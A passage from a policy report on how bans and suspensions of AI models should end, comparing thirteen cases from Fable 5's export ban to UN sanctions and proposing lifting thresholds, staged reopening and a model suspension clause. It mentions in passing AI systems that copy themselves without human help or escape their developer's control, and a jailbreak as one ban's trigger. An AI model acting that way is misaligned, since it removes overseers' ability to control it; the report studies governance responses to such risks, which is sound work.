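The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for governments to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. By July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and right among the signatories, and calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

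The statement makes both conditions necessary for lifting the ban, but it doesn't commit anyone to lift it once they are met. It also names no body to decide what counts as broad or strong. That vagueness probably helped people with very different views to sign, but a treaty would have to settle these questions.

The case for requiring public support is that everyone would live with the results of superintelligence, including people who accept that it would be safe but don't want it. Public support doesn't measure risk, however, so it doesn't fit Finke's criterion of accuracy. Finke's plan has no comparable condition. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own poll found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. This suggests that support for superintelligence is currently weak, but it doesn't show what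 the public would want after scientists had declared it safe.

A government could measure public support by referendum or repeated polls, and it could influence the result of either through the wording of the question. A treaty would also have to specify whose support counts. If it required a majority in every member country, a few million voters in one country could keep the ban in force for the whole world. Requiring a worldwide majority instead would let large countries overrule small ones, and people in some countries could not speak freely about the ban.

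### Those who want no end, and those who want no halt

Some people think nobody should ever develop certain AI capabilities. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* for this view, which implies a treaty with no exit condition. International law would still provide ways to end or leave it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree. A single party can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. Finke finds it hard to predict which changes would qualify, but thinks one likely example is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance to overtake its members.

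A permanent ban makes more sense for a capability than for an amount of computation. A treaty ban on systems that can copy themselves without human help would never go out of date, because it would target the danger directly. Finke thinks such bans might need no exit condition, but nobody yet has a reliable way to define and test for the forbidden abilities. Governments could permanently ban a few capabilities and temporarily limit computation, relaxing the limit as their tests improved.

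Opponents of a halt argue that it would sacrifice medical and economic benefits and give up America's lead. Some think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too unreliable to trust with it. Neither side can prove its case in advance, but if the optimists are right, a long halt would also delay the tools that could end it. Barnett and Scher ask under what conditions a secure, monitored project could continue during a halt, which suggests a possible compromise.

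Others would rather build defences against dangerous AI, or wait and pause later. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always be easier to carry out than to defend against. They add that waiting would let chips spread and might produce a model that is already dangerous to run. Governments would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

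The objection most relevant to how a halt ends is that its inspectors, chip registers and checks on researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but think a private race would be worse, because it could give perhaps one to ten people control of superintelligence. Governments could not answer the objection by ending the inspections before the halt, since nobody would trust a halt without inspections. As long as the treaty has no conditions for lifting the halt, people who accept the monitoring as temporary have no assurance that it will end.

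## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares twelve coercive actions and one bill. In every row except drilling, Iran and Russia, the whole measure continues if nobody makes a decision.

| Case | Trigger | Exit condition | Time limit | If nobody decides | Who verifies | Reversibility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 2026 | Fear of foreign military use; a jailbreak | None in writing | None | Continues | Commerce Department | Access returns in a day | Ended after 18 days |
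| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data leak, then wider privacy complaints | Seven published measures | One month, until the panel ratified the ban | Continues until OpenAI meets the measures | Nobody named | Access returns the same day | Ended after four weeks |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Handling of personal data | Compliance with privacy law | None reported | Continues | Privacy commission | Downloads return quickly | Ended after two months |
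| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | None published | None reported | Continues | Nobody; the ministry accepted a letter | Access returns quickly | Ended after about three weeks |
| SenseTime on the Entity List | Surveillance in Xinjiang | Changed conduct, but removal is optional | None | Continues | Several departments, unanimously | The right to buy returns; lost sales do not | In force since 2019 |
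| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Dispute over military use | None in writing | None | Continues | The Pentagon, or a court | Contracts may not return | One of two designations in force |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Two crashes | Approved repair of each aircraft | None | Continues | FAA, outside experts, foreign regulators | Each aircraft flies again once repaired | Ended after 20 months |
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Explosion and spill | Threats "sufficiently addressed" | Six months | Lapses | Interior Department | Drilling resumes, if the rigs have stayed | Ended seven weeks early |
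| UN sanctions on Iraq, 1990 | Invasion of Kuwait | Disarmament, as judged by the Council | None | Continues | Inspectors, then the Council | Trade returns; lost years do not | Mostly ended after 13 years |
| Iran snapback, 2025 | Complaint that Iran broke the deal | A vote to keep the relief | 30 days | Sanctions return | Nobody named | Hard: the power to repeat it expired | States dispute whether sanctions apply |
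| Force in Libya, 2011 | Attacks on civilians | None from the Council | None | Continues | The states using force | Almost none | Ended after seven months |
| EU measures against Russia | War in Ukraine | For the assets: peace and compensation | Six months for sanctions; none for the assets | Sanctions lapse; assets stay frozen | EU governments | Trade returns; released assets would not | In force |
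| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A serious incident | None | None | Continues | Nobody named to test a repair | The developer must keep the weights | In committee in late November 2026 |

### What decides how long a measure lasts

A written exit condition does not reliably predict how soon a measure ends. Fable 5 had none and came back sooner than ChatGPT, which had a numbered list. How hard it is to comply and how many parties must agree to stop seem to matter more. Within weeks, Anthropic could offer a filter, OpenAI some web forms and X a letter, and each had only one authority to satisfy. Iraq and SenseTime faced several parties, any of which could refuse to end the measures.

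Two cases don't fit this pattern. The FAA alone controlled the American grounding of the 737 MAX, but the grounding lasted twenty months because the repair was difficult and the FAA insisted on proof. The Pentagon could drop its designation of Anthropic tomorrow without asking anyone, but Anthropic will not do what the Pentagon apparently wants in return. This report covers only thirteen cases, most of them included because they are famous, so any such pattern is a hunch.

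Exit conditions still matter when the repair is expensive, and customers need to know the terms in either case.

The default rule matters most when the people who have to decide disagree. The EU's sanctions lapse by default, but governments have agreed to renew them for over a decade. Salazar's moratorium would also have lapsed, but he lifted it first. In the Security Council, by contrast, one permanent member could keep the sanctions on Iraq in place, and four votes out of fifteen were too few to stop the sanctions on Iran from returning. Drafters who expect disagreement should therefore spend more time on the default rule than on the end date.

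The shortest bans also ended on the weakest evidence. Indonesia accepted a letter, while the FAA wanted simulations, test flights and a second opinion. Indonesia was partly careless, but it also needed less evidence than the FAA, because a ministry can block a chatbot again in an afternoon and nobody could have undone a third crash. Authorities can reasonably accept weaker evidence when a mistake would do less harm, and they can estimate roughly how much weaker it can be.

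### A rule for review points

Let *p* be the chance that the danger remains, *L* the monthly loss if the authority lifts the measure while it does, and *K* the monthly cost of continuing. Lifting has an expected cost of *pL* a month, and continuing costs *K*. The authority should lift the measure when

*p* < *K* / *L*.

(The earlier rule for expiry dates had *K* + *L* in the denominator, because it counted the cost of waiting only if the system was in fact safe. When *L* is much larger than *K*, the two rules give almost the same answer.)

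Suppose keeping Larkspur's model offline costs 50 a month, and restoring it with its fault intact would cost 1,000 a month. The threshold is 5%. The board initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the fault remains. It orders a test that 95% of repaired systems and 10% of dangerous ones pass.

If the model passes, the chance that it is still dangerous is

0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%.

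After the model passes one test, the chance that it is dangerous is still too high, so the suspension continues. Passing a second, independent test lowers that chance to 1.1%, and the board should then lift the suspension. A single test would have been enough if no more than 5% of dangerous systems could pass it.

With a snapback, if the regulator can detect the fault and suspend the model again after about a week, the loss in a bad month falls from 1,000 to perhaps 250. The threshold rises to 20%, so Larkspur has to pass the test only once instead of twice, even though the test is no better. This depends on the regulator being able to notice the fault. A right to suspend again within a day does little good if the intruders who use the model keep quiet about the fault.

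The passes must be independent, as with searches for a runaway system. If the second laboratory uses the same questions as the first, *p* stays close to 9.5% no matter how many certificates arrive.

The rule leaves out a good deal:

- It treats *K* as constant. Customers who leave in the third month may never return, and rivals use the time. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that critics thought the Fable 5 ban had helped Chinese open-source developers catch up.
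- It adds up losses that fall on different people. The developer and its customers bear most of *K*, and the public bears *L*. An official who will take the blame for an attack but not for a bankruptcy will wait too long.
- It ignores how the decision affects the next developer, who may hide a fault after seeing how long Larkspur waited.
- It takes *L* as known. For a model that helps people break into waterworks, someone can at least attempt an estimate. For loss of control, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the threshold with it.

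It also compares only lifting now with continuing for another month, as though the authority could always change its mind. Sometimes it can't.

### Option value, in both directions

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied the value of flexibility when a decision about land is irreversible and its benefits are uncertain. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest. Farmers who leave it standing can still clear it next year, once someone has found out whether its plants are worth more than the crops, but if they clear it now, nobody can preserve it later. Leaving it alone for now is therefore worth more than an ordinary comparison of expected benefits suggests, even to people who are not averse to risk. This extra value, called *option value* or more exactly *quasi-option value*,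 is how much better it is to wait and then choose than to make the best choice available today.

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to order Larkspur to delete its weights. There is a 30% chance that engineers will find a reliable repair within a year, which would make the model worth 100. Without a repair, restoring it would do net harm of 60. Restoring it today therefore has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12, while deletion has a value of zero, so a regulator that had to choose today should delete. If it could instead keep the weights in guarded storage for a year at a cost of 5, and restore the model only if the repair works, the expected value would be 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25. All 25 is option value, because the best choice today is worth zero. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve the weights makes sense on these grounds.

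A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, because it can't recall every copy. It also can't make sure that every copy receives a safety update, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out. Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit of 60 if it is harmless, which is 80% likely, and a loss of 200 if it is not. Publishing now has an expected value of 48 − 40 = 8, so a developer might go ahead. Suppose instead that the developer first offers the model only as a hosted service for a year, which brings a loss of 10 but reveals whether the model is harmless. The developer would then publish only a harmless model, so waiting has an expected value of 48 − 10 = 38.

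The same argument is therefore a reason for regulators not to rush to destroy weights and for developers not to rush to publish them, though people who favour one of these conclusions often overlook the other.

Option value can also be misused to justify almost any delay. Waiting is worthwhile only if someone can learn something in the meantime, as the OECD stresses. If nobody is working on Larkspur's repair, the year in storage brings a loss of 5 and no new information. If thieves might take the weights, the expected loss from theft counts against keeping them, and deletion becomes the better choice if that loss exceeds 25.

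In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of open weights, the value of letting defenders go first also depends partly on whether attackers can turn to another model. If a comparable model is already free to download, publishing Larkspur's adds little harm. If the loss is 20 instead of 200, publishing now is worth 44, which is more than waiting is worth.

Waiting can also do damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where spending too early wastes money that nobody can recover, and waiting too long allows warming that nobody can reverse. A suspension is similar. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a precautionary principle of paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. *K* is such a premium for a large developer, but for a small one whose only product is offline, the freeze itself may be the irreversible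 step.

The practical effect of this is uncertain. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. A regulator with a poor estimate of *L* should probably improve the estimate first.

### Does every step of a ladder need its own exit?

Some facts about an AI system can be learned only when people use it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by developing it further, which is risky because nobody can take the technology back, and by waiting, which has its own drawbacks. Restraint now preserves the option to stop later. Applied to a suspension, this favours reopening in steps, because a regulator that keeps everything offline until it is certain can learn only by waiting.

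The lifting rule supports the same advice for a different reason. Larkspur's suspension could be lifted in two steps. Letting vetted customers back would recover 30 of the monthly cost of 50 and expose the public to 200 of the possible loss of 1,000. The threshold for that step is 30/200, or 15%, and one passed test is enough to meet it. Opening the model to everyone would recover the other 20 and expose the public to the remaining 800, so the threshold is 20/800, or 2.5%, which takes two passed tests. A single exit condition for the whole suspension would have made the vetted customers wait unnecessarily for the second test.

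When steps differ greatly in cost or danger, each should have its own stopping condition. The condition for ending a severe step need only require proof that the next milder step would be enough, which is easier to prove than complete safety.

One drawback is that every extra condition gives the two sides something else to argue about and an authority another occasion to ask for more. Another is that a halfway step can become permanent. When the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, the company agreed but said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit. Someone also has to choose who gets early access. OpenAI's Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Published criteria would partly address that objection.

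A ladder between states can have a separate stopping condition for each step, but it also needs one event, such as a signed and verified settlement, that ends all of them. If two governments have escalated from covert sabotage to missile strikes and then agreed to peace, it would be absurd to make them negotiate an end to each step in turn.

### When review becomes routine

Setting a review point assumes that the reviewers might refuse to continue the measure. The United States has tested that assumption with national emergencies for half a century. The journalist Becky Little recounts that in 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Congress ended all four through the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that under the Act,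 an emergency lapses after a year by default, and Congress has a procedure for ending one sooner. To prevent the lapse, the President only has to publish a notice of continuation.

Presidents have published many notices continuing national emergencies. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and the White House continued it again in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The list shows that presidents ended 22 of the first 33 emergencies, declared between 1979 and September 2001, by order, sometimes because a newer emergency had replaced the old one. Nine were still in force in mid-2026. The status of another, from 1980, is unclear because no president seems to have ended or continued it.

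That leaves one emergency that the Brennan Center records as having expired for good, in 2013. It protected Russian property connected with uranium taken from nuclear weapons, and a year earlier the President had declared a new emergency that protected the same property. One other emergency, from 1995, lapsed for two months in 2018, apparently because a renewal notice came late. Apart from that lapse, the default rule seems to have ended nothing that a president wanted to keep.

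The number of emergencies in effect has also grown, from 38 in February 2021 (Federation of American Scientists, 2021) to 48 five years later, according to The Preamble's title.

Renewal is not in itself a sign of failure. American quarrels with Iran lasted all those years, and presidents ended two-thirds of the older emergencies, which the annual notice may have encouraged. But the Act's design makes a president unlikely to refuse renewal. He reviews his own power, needs no new evidence and loses nothing by renewing. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but he can veto the resolution, an advantage much like that of a permanent member of the Security Council. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) argues that Congress and the courts must now restrain the President.

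Requiring a legislature to vote on renewals doesn't necessarily bring an emergency to an end. Israel's parliament can declare an emergency for at most a year but can renew it by simple majority any number of times. The country has been under one since its creation, according to Bruce Ackerman (2004), a law professor at Yale. In *The Emergency Constitution*, he proposes making each renewal harder than the last. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Continuing for another two months would take 60% of the votes, the next two months 70%, and every extension after that 80%.

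Ackerman expects this to work partly because a president who knows he will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use his powers mildly from the start. Legislators who would not dare oppose him in the first week can vote yes twice and then vote no. Ackerman also wants opposition members to hold the majority on the oversight committees and see every document, because a government that needs more votes each time has more reason to hide its mistakes.

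Requiring more votes over time to continue a shutdown order would roughly reverse the Entity List's rule that one department can keep a company on the list. On a board of fifteen, continuing the suspension would take eight votes at first, then nine, then eleven, then twelve, at which point any four members could end it.

Ackerman, however, was writing about terrorist attacks and the detention of suspects. Panic fades after an attack, and each month in a cell does more harm to an innocent person, but an unrepaired model is as dangerous in the ninth month as in the first. If the majorities rose whether or not the model was repaired, Larkspur could leave it as it was, lobby four members of the board and wait. A better version would let the majorities rise only after the developer had produced some independent evidence of a repair, because until then the passage of time is no reason for release.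 After that, officials who still want to continue should have to convince more and more of their colleagues.

### A model clause

A legislature or regulator could put the following terms into an order suspending an AI model:

1. *Purpose.* The authority suspends public access to the named model because of the danger described in the annex. A different danger requires a separate order.
2. *Exit.* The suspension ends on the day two independent laboratories, using different methods, have certified that the model passes the tests in the annex.
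3. *Relaxation.* After the first certificate, the developer may reopen the model to customers who meet published criteria.
4. *Review.* A board votes every 60 days on whether to continue, and publishes its reasons. A simple majority is enough until the first certificate. After that, continuing takes 60%, then 70%, then 80%. If the vote falls short, the suspension ends.
5. *Default.* If the board fails to vote, the developer may reopen the model as in clause 3, and a court decides within 30 days whether the rest of the suspension continues.
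6. *Snapback.* If the danger in the annex recurs, the authority may restore the suspension at once for 14 days. Continuing it after that requires a vote under clause 4.
7. *Weights.* During the suspension, the developer keeps the weights secure and neither publishes nor deletes them.

Clause 2 is only as reliable as its tests. The figures in the Larkspur example depend on knowing how many dangerous systems pass, and for most dangers nobody knows this number. Laboratories could estimate it by planting faults in copies of a model and counting how many their test misses, but the estimate would cover only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

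Developers might also do only what the annex requires. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute makes this complaint about the AI Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), warning of "a sort of false baseline of safety" that companies meet instead of competing to be safer. He is probably right that some would. The clause limits the damage because it applies only to a model that is already offline for a stated reason and does not change the developer's other duties.

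Thierer thinks officials are more likely to misuse a shutdown power than to stop an emergency with it, and a tidy procedure may tempt them. Ackerman raises this objection to his own scheme: "If you build it, they will come". In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), a reply in the same journal, Tribe and Gudridge were wary of talk about leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril. In the case of AI, however, officials acted before any such scheme existed. Lutnick took Fable 5 offline without a shutdown law, using only an export rule and a letter. A stopping clause that makes such orders much easier to end seems worthwhile even though it also makes them a little more respectable, provided that it replaces the improvised powers instead of adding to them.

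Clause 5 is too generous for a system that has escaped its developer's control. A missed vote should not make such a system available to any customer, even a vetted one, so drafters would have to keep the full suspension in place until the court rules. Clause 7 has no effect on a model whose weights are already public.

The clause also assumes a court that both sides obey. A government that sabotages a foreign laboratory could announce its purpose and exit condition in much the same words, as MIRI's draft treaty would require. But if it kept up the sabotage after the laboratory had complied, the laboratory's government would have nobody to appeal to.
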